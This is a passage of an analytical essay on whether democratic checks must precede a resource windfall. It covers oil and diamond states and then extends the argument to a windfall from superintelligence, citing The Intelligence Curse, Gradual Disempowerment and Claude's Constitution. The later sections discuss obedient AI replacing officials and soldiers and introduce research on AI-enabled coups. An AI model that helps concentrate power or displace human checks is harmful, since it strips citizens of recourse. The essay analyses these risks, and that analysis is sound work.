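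A windfall did not clearly break a working parliament in any of these three countries. Soldiers also overthrew young parliaments in Pakistan in 1958 and Burma in 1962, without any comparable windfall. Oil money mattered more afterward, because it made the new rulers harder to remove.

### Venezuela

Venezuela became a democracy after its oil windfall, and one influential account holds that the oil money caused the change. Karl (1982), in *Petroleum and Political Pacts*, begins with a period that fits the rule well. Oil rose from 1.9% of exports in 1920 to 91.2% in 1935. Juan Vicente Gómez, the dictator in those years, spent the revenue on the country's first national army, a loyal bureaucracy and a police force to repress his opponents.

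Meanwhile, oil was weakening the landowners who supported him. It pushed up the value of the currency, which ruined coffee and cocoa exports. Oil companies offered good prices, so many landowners sold their land and went into trade in Caracas. Peasants left too, and the rural share of the population fell from 71% in 1936 to 37% in 1961. Venezuela's landowners could no longer support a strong rural conservative party like the one Chile's landowners had. Oil also provided jobs for the growing urban middle class, which wanted reform.

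Venezuela's first attempt at democracy began in 1945 and ended in a coup in 1948. The next dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, spent so heavily during the oil boom of the 1950s that he could not pay his contractors. When he arranged a plebiscite in 1957 to stay in office, business leaders, the Church and part of the army turned against him. He fled in January 1958 after a general strike.

The main parties then agreed on how to share power before they held an election. Under the Pact of Punto Fijo and an economic programme that went with it, every presidential candidate accepted the same basic terms:

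- The army got modern equipment, better pay and an implicit promise that nobody would hold it to account for the dictatorship.
- The Church got larger subsidies and more independence.
- Business got cheap credit, protection from imports and a promise of no expropriation.
- Workers got union rights, housing and social programmes.
- Each party that signed got a share of ministries and state jobs, whoever won.

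The Communists, who had helped lead the resistance, got nothing. Oil paid for what the groups in the pact received, so none of them had to give up much. Karl writes that Venezuelan firms paid the lowest taxes in Latin America while the governments could afford to support the region's highest wages. Herb notes that Venezuela was also the basis for Thad Dunning's argument that oil can make the rich less afraid of democracy.

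Karl doubted that Venezuela's democracy would last. The pacts were based on the assumption that oil revenue would never run out, their negotiators were growing old, and dividing the state among the parties bred corruption. Despite the elections, checks on the president were also weak. The 1961 constitution gave him control of underground resources and the right to appoint state governors and the heads of state companies. Congressional committees had little money or staff to question how he used these powers.

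Oil prices fell in the 1980s. In February 1989 riots broke out in Venezuela over bus fares, and troops killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidential election of December 1998, when oil was cheaper than it had been for more than a decade. *Recent Venezuelan Political Studies*, a review essay, notes that many of the writers who now saw oil and the pacts as a disadvantage had earlier seen them as a blessing. This is a reason to be wary of their explanation, because it uses the same factors to account for both forty years of democracy and its decline.

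The timing of Venezuela's oil booms and busts explains a little of what happened. The old parties lost voters' trust when oil revenue was low, and Chávez removed the checks on the presidency mostly when it was high. A new constitution abolished the Senate in 1999. Chávez dismissed some 18,000 striking employees of the state oil company in 2003, his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004, and from 2005 a fund outside the normal budget took in more than $100 billion. When the opposition won control of the National Assembly in 2015, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, the court annulled most of the assembly's acts.

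American forces captured Venezuela's ruler, Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and President Trump said that the United States would take charge, perhaps together with Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, according to Fortune (2026). Maduro's government stayed in place, and Rodríguez became acting president. Garcia Cano (2026), in *Delcy Rodríguez calls for opening oil industry to foreign investment*, reports that Washington planned to control the revenue from oil exports, and that Rodríguez described two funds to receive it, one for health services and one for infrastructure. By November, wages and pensions had accounted for $14.71 billion, or 99%, of the payments from two oil-fed funds, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says Pay Takes 99% of Oil Funds* (2026).

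Venezuelans still have no date for an election. Rodríguez's 180-day mandate was due to run out in early July, and *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (MercoPress, 2026) found no clarity about what would follow. She was still in office on 29 October, when she promised a vote under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026). The American government supports a plan for her to declare the presidency vacant in 2027 (RTVE, *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027*, 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, whose party probably won the 2024 election, has returned and is willing to negotiate. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, would "ideally" like an election in 2027 but wants four reforms first and guarantees nothing (The Rio Times,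 *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027*, 2026).

### Mexico and Indonesia

Mexico was the world's second-largest oil producer in 1921, and one party governed it from 1929 to 2000. The giant offshore Cantarell field brought a second windfall at the end of the 1970s. The ruling party, the PRI, lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Production was then close to its all-time peak, and oil supplied around a third of public revenue, so Mexico became democratic while it still had substantial oil income.

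Indonesia had exported oil since colonial times. It held a free election in 1955, but President Sukarno had replaced the elected parliament by 1960, well before the oil windfall of the 1970s. General Suharto, who took power in 1966, received that windfall, and at its height oil and gas provided more than half of government revenue. After prices collapsed in 1986, his government turned to taxes and manufactured exports. The Asian financial crisis forced Suharto from power in May 1998, and Indonesians voted freely a year later. This sequence fits the finding of Andersen, Hamang and Ross that countries tend to become more democratic once oil declines.

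Karl groups both countries with Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, which have large populations and small oil reserves compared with Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. Income per head in Indonesia was only $170 at the time of the 1974 boom. No government could have put most Indonesians on the public payroll the way Kuwait's did with its citizens.

Ruling parties, unlike ruling families, can also lose an election and win a later one. The PRI regained the presidency in 2012, and Golkar, Suharto's party, won the most seats in parliament in 2004. A Gulf prince who gives up power has no comparable party to fall back on. Since the early 1980s, the oil producers of Latin America have become democratic, while those of the Middle East have not. Smith and Waldner explain such regional differences in a similar way, by the institutions of an autocracy and the groups that support it.

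Mexico's checks on government power are under strain again. In 2024 the governing party, Morena, changed the constitution so that voters elect judges. Critics fear this will put the courts under the party's control. Oil matters much less to the budget than it did in 2000, so it is not an obvious cause of the strain.

### Botswana

Botswana's parliament dated from an election in 1965. The country became independent in September 1966, and geologists found its first great diamond deposit, at Orapa, in 1967. The parliament survived the windfall, which suggests that a check on government does not have to be old to do so.

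Botswana's government moved quickly, passing a law in 1967 that transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state, although the Orapa diamond deposit lay in the home territory of the president, Seretse Khama. By 1975 the state owned half of the mining company, and diamonds later supplied around half of the state's revenue. Two other things may have helped democracy survive. Tswana chiefs had long discussed public matters with the men of the community in open assemblies, and Botswana had only police and no army until 1977. By then the country had held three general elections.

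Botswana is unusual for Africa. Smith and Waldner cite a study of 46 African countries from 1960 to 1995 by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon, in which the most resource-dependent countries scored about 1.6 points lower on the Polity democracy scale than the least dependent.

The same party won every election in Botswana for 58 years, so nobody could be sure that voters were able to remove a government. On 30 October 2024, the party fell from 38 seats to 4. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete, and Duma Boko took office. Diamond sales had dropped by about half that year. The election showed that voters could remove a government, but it remains unclear whether diamond money had helped the party win for so long.

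### Trinidad and Tobago

Whether Trinidad's checks on government came before its windfall depends on which windfall is meant. Commercial oil production began in 1908, when a British governor ran the colony, and all adults got the vote only in 1946. But the large revenues came with the price rises of 1973–74, eleven years after the country became independent with its own parliament in 1962.

Trinidad and Tobago's windfall was very large for its population. In Herb's ranking of countries by rents per citizen, it comes just below Saudi Arabia and Oman and above Libya. Yet voters have changed the government many times, first in 1986, when oil prices had collapsed and the opposition won 33 of 36 seats, and most recently in April 2025.

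Democracy in Trinidad and Tobago had two close calls. Part of the army mutinied in 1970, and the coast guard blocked its road to the capital. In 1990 an armed Islamist group held the prime minister and much of parliament hostage for six days, but the army stayed loyal. Oil workers had had a strong union since 1937, long before independence, so an organised group outside the government could stop production.

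### Guyana

Guyana's governments rigged elections for more than two decades, until a free vote in 1992. In May 2015, a coalition led by David Granger won an election by a single seat, and days later ExxonMobil announced a huge oil discovery in the country. Production began in December 2019.

In December 2018, a member of the coalition voted with the opposition, and the government lost a vote of confidence by 33 votes to 32. The government argued in court that a majority of the 65 members was 34. The Caribbean Court of Justice, which sits in Trinidad and is Guyana's final court of appeal, rejected that argument in 2019, and an election followed in March 2020. An official then announced figures for the largest district that did not match the polling stations' tallies, of which the parties had copies. A recount under Caribbean observers gave the opposition a lead of about 15,000 votes. Granger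 left office five months after the election, following further court rulings and American visa bans.

Two of the checks that worked here, the court and the observers, were foreign, so the government could not control them. It is unclear whether they would have been enough after ten years of oil money rather than ten weeks.

The new president, Irfaan Ali, replaced the law on Guyana's oil fund in December 2021, while opposition members tried to carry off the ceremonial mace to stop the vote. The law set how much of one year's deposits the government could spend in the next: all of the first $500 million, 75% of the second, 50% of the third, 25% of the fourth and very little beyond that. After a year with deposits of $2 billion, the limit was

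500 + 375 + 250 + 125 = $1,250 million

or 62.5% of the money. In 2024 the government raised the limits. These limits are much looser than Norway's 3%, but Guyana is far poorer and has better reasons to build roads and hospitals now. A more serious worry is how easily a small majority can change them, without the agreement among large parties that supports Norway's rule.

Ali's party won again in September 2025, with 36 of 65 seats. A party only a few months old, led by a businessman under American sanctions, came second.

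### What separates the cases

| Country | Checks | Large revenues from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Parliament from 1906, with long interruptions | Mid-1950s | Coup in 1953, then dictatorship |
| Nigeria | Elected parliament at independence in 1960 | Around 1970 | Coups in 1966 and 1983; elected governments since 1999 |
| Libya | Parliament from 1952, without parties | Early 1960s | Coup in 1969 |
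| Venezuela | Lasting democracy from 1958 | 1920s | Held for four decades, eroded from 1999 |
| Mexico | Competitive elections by 1997 | 1910s, again from the late 1970s | Opposition won in 2000 |
| Indonesia | Free elections in 1999 | 1970s | Still holds competitive elections |
| Botswana | Elected parliament from 1965 | Mid-1970s | Held; first change of party in 2024 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Universal suffrage in 1946, independence in 1962 | 1973–74 | Held |
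| Guyana | Free elections from 1992 | 2020 | Holding so far |

The age of a country's democratic institutions is a poor guide to whether they lasted in these cases. Botswana's parliament was two years old when diamonds were discovered, and it survived, while Venezuela's democracy was 41 years old when it began to break down. Very old parliaments may still be safer, but these cases can't show whether they are, because no country in the table had anything like Norway's century and a half of parliamentary history.

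Sources of income outside the state's control help to explain why Mexico does not fit the rule, since its large private economy could pay for opposition parties and newspapers. They explain less about Botswana, which relied heavily on diamonds, and Trinidad, which relied heavily on oil. In Venezuela, business leaders brought down a dictator in 1958 even though they owed much of their wealth to state contracts and subsidies.

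Control of the army separates the cases best. Soldiers ended elected government or deposed the ruler in Iran, Nigeria and Libya, and Chávez came from the army. Botswana had no army in the dangerous early years, and most of Trinidad's security forces stayed loyal. The argument risks being circular, since a coup is itself a loss of control over the army. But some of this was visible beforehand. In 1906, Iran's only effective troops answered to the shah and to Russian officers, and the Majlis had none.

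Foreign powers have both undermined and supported democracy in oil states. Britain and the United States helped overthrow Mosaddegh, and outside pressure helped get Guyana's votes counted. Parliaments seem to do badly when they threaten a foreign company's oil, as the Majlis did in 1951 and Kuwait's council did in 1938. Karl reports that fear of American intervention was one reason Venezuela's democrats did not nationalise the oil industry in 1958.

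A fall in revenue is dangerous for whoever is in charge. Pérez Jiménez in 1958, Nigeria's elected government in 1983, Trinidad's governing party in 1986, Venezuela's old parties in 1998 and Botswana's governing party in 2024 all lost power after revenue fell. Voters who could change the government did so and kept the system, but the system itself was at risk where they could not, or where they no longer trusted any of the parties. This pattern comes from a few hand-picked countries, and the shah of Iran and King Idris of Libya both fell while revenue was high.

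### Rewording the rule

The rule that democratic institutions must come before a resource windfall does not hold everywhere. Venezuela, Mexico and Indonesia all built working democracies after the money had arrived, and Venezuela's lasted four decades. A narrower version of the rule does hold, because no country with resource rents per citizen on the scale of Kuwait's or Qatar's has built lasting checks on government after its windfall. Trinidad comes closest to being an exception, if its windfall is dated to 1908.

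The weak form needs a condition. "Checks in place before the windfall" covers both Botswana's parliament, which held, and Libya's, which had no parties in it. A version that fits the cases would be:

*A windfall tends to strengthen whoever controls the money and the army when it arrives, for as long as the money lasts. Existing checks survive if people outside the government have the means to defend them. Where there are no checks, they can develop later, but mainly where rents are small per citizen or shrinking.*

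This version of the rule puts less weight on dates than the original. It is close to the view in Karl's *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (2007) that the harm comes from the arrangements people build around oil, not from the oil itself. It also allows for damage short of collapse. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states, going back to the late 1920s, that linked more oil and coal to less competitive elections for governor.

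The condition about means of defence is useful only if one can judge it in advance. That requires knowing who commands a country's troops, who besides the state can pay for an opposition, whether judges depend on the government for their jobs, and whether the parties get their own copies of the vote count. Guyana's parties do get copies, and its final court is abroad. But by late 2025 the country was pumping about 900,000 barrels of oil a day, more than one for every resident, which puts its rents per citizen close to the Gulf's. If the reworded rule is right, Guyana's governing party will be hard to beat while production is rising, and the opposition's best chance will come when the oil price falls.

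## How is the argument applied to a windfall from superintelligence?

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that advanced AI could turn most countries into something like rentier states. Governments and companies living on income from AI, they argue, will lose their reason to invest in people. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving past AGI, so the argument applies with more force to superintelligence.

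According to this argument, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A software company offers high salaries and free meals because it can't make its products without programmers. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, the government and the company both lose their financial reason to look after people. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that gets no return from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools.

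Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue for signs of this change. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. They think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to depend on AI companies the way these countries' revenue depends on oil or mining.

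Drago and Laine see two main ways for a country to escape the resource curse. It can govern the resource well, or it can build an economy in which people's work still matters. They write that Norway escaped "through excellent governance alone", though they quote Holden's warning about copying it. But Norway also had the second kind of protection, because most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes outside the oil industry, so the state still needed them. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti for the claim that fairly democratic countries avoid the damage. In that study, those countries are India and Colombia.

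They mention a third route, which Eibl and Hertog found in Oman, where fear of revolt made the ruler spend on the population. They reject it as a model because the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, and one who gives in under threat can return to repression later. They also expect AI to let governments spot nearly every threat early, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. They conclude that democracy is "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping the curse.

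### Laine's earlier essay

The series grew out of *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which Laine published in December 2024. Laine starts by arguing that talent is hard to buy, because a rich person who wants results has to find gifted people, judge them correctly and persuade them to take the job. AI workers remove all three problems, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a copy of the best one. Money then buys more than ever, while most people lose their only bargaining power, which came from their labour.

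Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same rate of return, so the economy could grow enormously while each person's share of it stayed the same.

Laine's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. That sounds closer to Kuwait than to the real Norway, where citizens can vote out the people who manage the oil money. Laine sees democracy as the best thing in people's favour, but worries that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

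Drago then made the comparison with oil explicit and gave the problem its name. A footnote to that first post had already predicted that Oman's model would not solve the problem and that Norway's might. *AI risk and the resource curse* gives a simpler version of the same worry. The ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil and use the proceeds to hire security forces, so the ruler has little reason to care whether the population thrives.

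### Five premises

Drago and Laine do not present their case as a formal argument about the order of events. Put in that form, it needs five premises:

1. Income from AI becomes most of the economy.
2. A few companies or governments control that income.
3. Those in control do not need the public's work, including the work of soldiers and officials.
4. Only checks that already bind them can make them share.
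5. Nobody can add such checks afterwards.

If all five premises hold, people will share power over the AI windfall only if checks are in place before it arrives. Even then, early checks might not be enough, because they might not survive. The argument depends on all five premises being true, so someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

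The argument assumes that AI income will become most of the economy. Oil income came close to this in several Gulf states, but whether AI income will do so is a question about technology that the history of oil can't help answer. Gulf states also sell to foreigners whose own economies run on people's work and spending. If AI replaces workers everywhere, it is unclear who would be left to buy anything. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and very rich individuals would trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another in pursuit of their own goals, such as territory or a colony on Mars. That is possible, but no oil state has worked this way.

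**A few actors control the windfall.** This was true in the Gulf from the start because the oil companies paid the rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI companies, the governments of the countries they operate in, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity to hold a similar position, because advanced AI requires so much capital. One reader objected that an AI company, unlike the owner of an oilfield, must keep spending to stay ahead of rivals who may build something stronger or cheaper.

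Such competition could push prices down towards costs, leaving little rent in the strict sense. But it would do little for workers, because cheap AI replaces them just as well as expensive AI, and the income goes to whoever owns the land, energy and machines.

Whoever controls superintelligence would not need the public's work. Gulf rulers have managed without most of their citizens' work, but they still need migrant workers, soldiers and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper uses rentier states as an example of what happens when the dependence weakens.

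AI could end a ruler's dependence on people to defend him. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1979 and still fell, because too few people were willing to defend him. A ruler with machines for soldiers would not have that problem. This seems to be the most important difference between AI and oil, and it makes the outlook for AI worse.

The claim that only existing checks can compel sharing is false for oil, because fear of revolt also compelled sharing in Oman. Drago and Laine are right that a ruler can reverse such generosity, but Oman's has lasted for decades. Their case therefore depends on the prediction that AI will make revolt hopeless, which is plausible but can't be tested against the history of oil.

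Countries can add checks on government after a windfall, as Venezuela, Mexico and Indonesia did after their oil money arrived. But they have mostly managed it where rents were small per citizen or shrinking, and Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify because the world will not need its oil forever, and Drago and Laine find it unsurprising that the kingdom has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A government living on AI would have no comparable reason to start needing its people again. If so, the usual way out of an oil autocracy would not be available.

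*Position* (2026) argues from this last premise that governments must tax tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure the use of AI, before they lose all incentive to do so. (It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.) Passing the law early would not be enough, because a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it or keep the money unless someone were still able to stop that government.

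Drago and Laine also think early checks are not enough. Later in the series they write that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable" and that weak democracies will crumble. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that governments and companies keep needing people for as long as possible. Yet they credit Norway's escape to governance alone, which is consistent with this advice only if AI is a much harder test than oil, as they believe it is.

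### Being looked after

Some people see little to fear in the Gulf's example. Greenspun (2026), in *AI economy terminates as petrostate?*, writes that being a citizen of a typical petrostate "isn't terrible", leaving Venezuela aside. His example is a friend who owns a three-unit building in San Francisco and worries about its value if AI eliminates most programming jobs. Greenspun considered the extreme case, in which AI and robots produce all of GDP, and concluded that the friend would still get rent because the government would pay it. Rulers of petrostates usually house and feed their citizens with whatever the elite has not stolen, and the government could raise the money by nationalising the 20 most successful AI companies.

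This is a fair description of how Kuwaitis live, but it assumes a government strong enough to take over the AI companies and willing to share the proceeds. Equatorial Guinea's ruler had about as much money per head as Oman's and shared very little of it.

Bryn Barnard, who taught art in Kuwait for five years, looks at the same country more closely in *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* (2026). Migrants, who outnumber Kuwaitis about three to one, stand in for robots in his comparison. Citizens can count on government jobs, which they almost never lose. Barnard found his students creative but often unpractised at simple tasks that maids had always done for them. Every year, hundreds of Kuwaitis on government scholarships come home early from foreign universities because they cannot do the work. Others have used their security to make careers in television or painting, so the effect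 varies, and one teacher's impressions are limited evidence.

Barnard is concerned with skill and purpose. But skill also affects power, because people who cannot do the work a country depends on gain no power by refusing to do it.

In a later conversation, Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, Barnard describes Kuwait's campaign to strip people of citizenship as a way to shrink the number entitled to benefits. Saving money may not be the government's main motive, but those who lost citizenship also lost their claim to the oil money, through a decision they could not vote on. Barnard thinks any state that promises lifelong security may come under pressure to narrow the group that qualifies.

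Elected governments take benefits away too. The US Congress let the expanded child tax credit lapse at the end of 2021, although it had sharply reduced child poverty. The parents who lost it could still vote, campaign and try to get it back. Someone who lives on a gift from whoever controls the AI has no such means and, if the five premises hold, cannot strike or revolt either. The argument is therefore about power even if everyone ends up rich, because even a large gift can be withdrawn.

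The argument applies even if whoever controls the windfall is kind. Some people hope that one company or country will take a decisive lead and use it well, but Drago and Laine reply that there is "no recourse" if that actor turns out to be corrupt or a later transfer of power goes wrong. Kuwait's emir accepted an elected parliament in 1962, and a successor suspended it in 2024.

A government that is generous to its citizens may also exclude foreigners. Laine expects countries with a basic income to find it hard to extend the payments to noncitizens, and fears a worldwide caste system based on country of birth. The Gulf states already have such a system on a small scale, but migrants there can at least earn wages because employers need their work. Countries with enough robots would have no economic reason to admit migrants.

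### Norway and Congo

Drago and Laine compare Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, but where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A reader of the series objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to be useful examples, and that nobody has come close to proving that good institutions alone saved Norway.

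The essays' figures partly support this reader. Norway and Congo get similar shares of state revenue from resources, so dependence on resources cannot explain why one is rich and the other poor. Better institutions could explain it, but so could decades of war in Congo, or the fact that Norway was already rich in 1960. Most of the $24 trillion in minerals is also still in the ground, where it produces no rent and so cannot have corrupted a government.

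In reply, the authors asked what the correct explanation was and quoted Karl's 1997 book on oil states. Karl argues that a government's sources of revenue shape its institutions, so countries that depend on the same export come to resemble one another unless they had already built a capable state. That exception is nearly the same as the order argument. But Karl's theory is about many countries, and it doesn't make the comparison between Norway and the Gulf any sounder. Sweden and Jordan better indicate what Norway and the Gulf would have been like without oil, and comparing against them leaves less for the order of events to explain.

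Another reader pointed out that many of the failed rentier states were poor before their windfalls. Rich countries will already have schools and pensions when the AI windfall comes, and taking these away is harder than never providing them. Cuts could cause serious unrest, so even selfish leaders might prefer to keep paying. This fits Eibl and Hertog's view that welfare systems last once people are used to them. The argument fails if AI makes unrest harmless to those in charge, so the disagreement again depends on whether revolt will still be possible.

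A third reader counted the democracies that were already rich before they gained wealth from natural resources. Norway was the only one, and it had stayed democratic. The reader put the success rate at 100%, well aware that the sample was a single country.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from Norway. It acknowledges that petroleum rents are "obviously not AI rents", but treats the oil fund as proof that a capable state can turn concentrated rents into lasting public assets. In its model, two countries with equally capable AI can end up with very different levels of inequality, depending on whether the state can locate, measure and claim part of the profits. Revenue increases most when the public share rises from low to moderate.

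Oil is fairly easy to tax because a field in the North Sea can't move, but AI companies can shift profits abroad, and perhaps data centres too. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, that would give the companies the kind of influence over government that Kuwait's pearl merchants once had over their sheikh because they could leave. The public would lack this influence because it would have no assets of its own to withdraw.

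### If generosity costs almost nothing

One objection, for which Laine's own essay provides the arithmetic, is that nobody may need to force the owners of AI to share. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to equal $500,000 for every person on Earth. That is roughly 16 doublings, which would take eight years if the economy doubled every six months. Alexander likewise allows that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings".

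Building on this, readers of the essays argue that AI will create unimaginable wealth and that at least some of its owners will care a little about other people. A little care is enough, they say, when helping everyone costs a millionth of a fortune. One reader compared these owners to vegans, who care about animals even though they gain no power by it.

Drago and Laine agree that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable through a great deal of inequality and loss of power. But they see no natural limit to greed or to competition between states, and note that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply in the richest period in history. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that did not. They cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on how new technology can force such choices. When bronze was the best material for weapons, it was so scarce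 that a small chariot-riding elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread out again.

The reply about competition is weak once sharing is cheap. In an economy that doubles every six months, giving away a millionth of one's wealth delays one's growth by about 23 seconds, which is unlikely to decide an arms race. The reply has more force in the early years, when the same help would take a much larger share of wealth. If growth is slower than in Laine's example, those years could last most of a lifetime.

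The reply based on greed is stronger, and the oil cases support it. Equatorial Guinea's ruler neglected basic health care even though it would have taken only a small part of the country's resource rents. The example of the vegans is not very reassuring either, since factory farming continues in countries that could easily afford to end it. The outcome depends on whether the people in control care even a little, and an unchecked ruler may not.

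Even if cheap generosity worked perfectly, it would address only the fear of poverty. Drago and Laine's last reply is that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power. Someone could receive $500,000 and still have no say in whether the payments continue or how the rest of the wealth is used.

Alexander thinks voters might solve the problem themselves. They reject wealth taxes today partly because capitalism still drives growth, but may feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A tax high enough to push the return on capital below the growth rate of the economy would shrink the largest fortunes as a share of the whole. Suppose a fortune equal to 1% of the economy grows by 20% a year after tax while the economy grows by 30%. After ten years its share is

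1% × (1.20 / 1.30)¹⁰ = 0.45%

even if the owner never spends any of it. This requires a government that still answers to voters and can still make the owners pay. Alexander therefore suggests working to keep the government democratic, and proposes on Astral Codex Ten that officials check whose orders an AI system follows when its maker and the government disagree. A polite letter from the White House might be enough to settle that in the government's favour, Alexander thinks, if it came early. In a country without checks, though, an AI that obeys the government obeys the ruler.

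## Would democratic checks survive that windfall?

Democratic checks might not survive a windfall from superintelligence, because they depend on people whose work AI could take over. Germany's democracy depended on such people in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The army's commanders declined to fight the rebels. But millions of workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. He gave up after four days.

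The constitution Kapp tried to overthrow was only seven months old, so his failure had little to do with long democratic habit. He failed because the people whose work he needed refused to do it. If machines had run the trains, the ministries and the bank, the strike would have achieved nothing.

Oil never freed Norway's governments from this kind of dependence. They still drew most of their revenue from the mainland economy and needed Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill all of these roles, Norway would still have its elections and laws, but fewer people would be able to stop a government that wanted to ignore them.

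### Taxpayers and workers

Taxpayers rarely force a government to change course by refusing to pay. Their influence is mostly the indirect kind that Drago and Laine describe, in which a government invests in people because it depends on taxing their earnings. Labour accounts for about 60% of US GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. If most of that income moved to the owners of AI, a government could raise as much revenue by taxing a few companies instead. It could then come to neglect the public without any minister deciding to, and voters might take years to notice.

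Workers can act much faster. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 nearly stopped the country's oil exports, which hurt the shah even though he had little need of taxpayers. In July 2022 a strike threatened more than half of Norway's gas exports, and the government imposed arbitration within a day. Even in an oil economy, a few thousand people can threaten the windfall. An AI company with automated data centres, power plants and repair crews would not be vulnerable to such a strike.

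The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned in 2022 that workers lose both economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. Drago and Laine propose building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), which quotes Brynjolfsson, doubts that this distinction is clear or would last, because skills that machines assist today may later become obsolete. That doubt seems justified for superintelligence, so Drago and Laine's proposal would probably only delay the loss of bargaining power.

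### Officials and soldiers

Officials can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, Lawfare, 2026) lists three reasons American officials are willing to do so: they have their own moral and political commitments, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, and a later president could have them prosecuted if they obey. An AI system has no career to lose and cannot be sent to prison. Its builders will make it keep secrets and, unless the law requires otherwise, will probably optimise it for obedience.

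Numbers make leaks more likely. Suppose that 100 officials know of a crime and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

A hundred copies of the same AI model would mostly make the same choice, so the chance would stay close to 5%. That uniformity would help if the developer had trained the model to report crimes, since every copy would then report them.

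Officials also limit a government by being few and hard to direct. DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the real constraint on presidents has always been "practical, not constitutional". Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) gives the example of immigration. No agency can pursue everyone who overstays a visa, so officials choose whom to pursue and can show mercy. An AI system could identify every case and issue every order. Legislators wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences, so total enforcement would punish people far more than legislators intended.

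Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also expects AI to apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government, which no president could do through millions of employees. None of this requires superintelligence. By April 2026, US agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The count doesn't measure how many officials AI has replaced, and it is weak evidence of how much discretion has moved to machines.

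An obedient civil service can help democracy, because voters choose a president to carry out a programme and officials who dislike it can obstruct it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and don't oppose AI in government. But the officials who slow down a lawful policy are also the ones who might refuse to help cancel an election, and replacing them with obedient AI removes both kinds of resistance.

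If every other democratic check fails, soldiers can still refuse to fire. The Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed when their troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Norway's own checks exist partly because King Oscar could not be sure that force would work. When he gave way to the Storting in 1884, many of its supporters belonged to volunteer rifle clubs.

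Developers could try to build this kind of refusal into AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, points out that society normally reserves such conscientious objection for people, such as soldiers and doctors.

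If the training worked, an army of such models could be harder to misuse than a human one. But a government that didn't want its AI army to have a conscience could buy a more obedient model from someone else or train its own, whereas human soldiers have consciences whether or not the government wants them to.

### A coup with very few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed accomplices, who may refuse to help or reveal the plot, and the paper describes several ways AI could remove that need.

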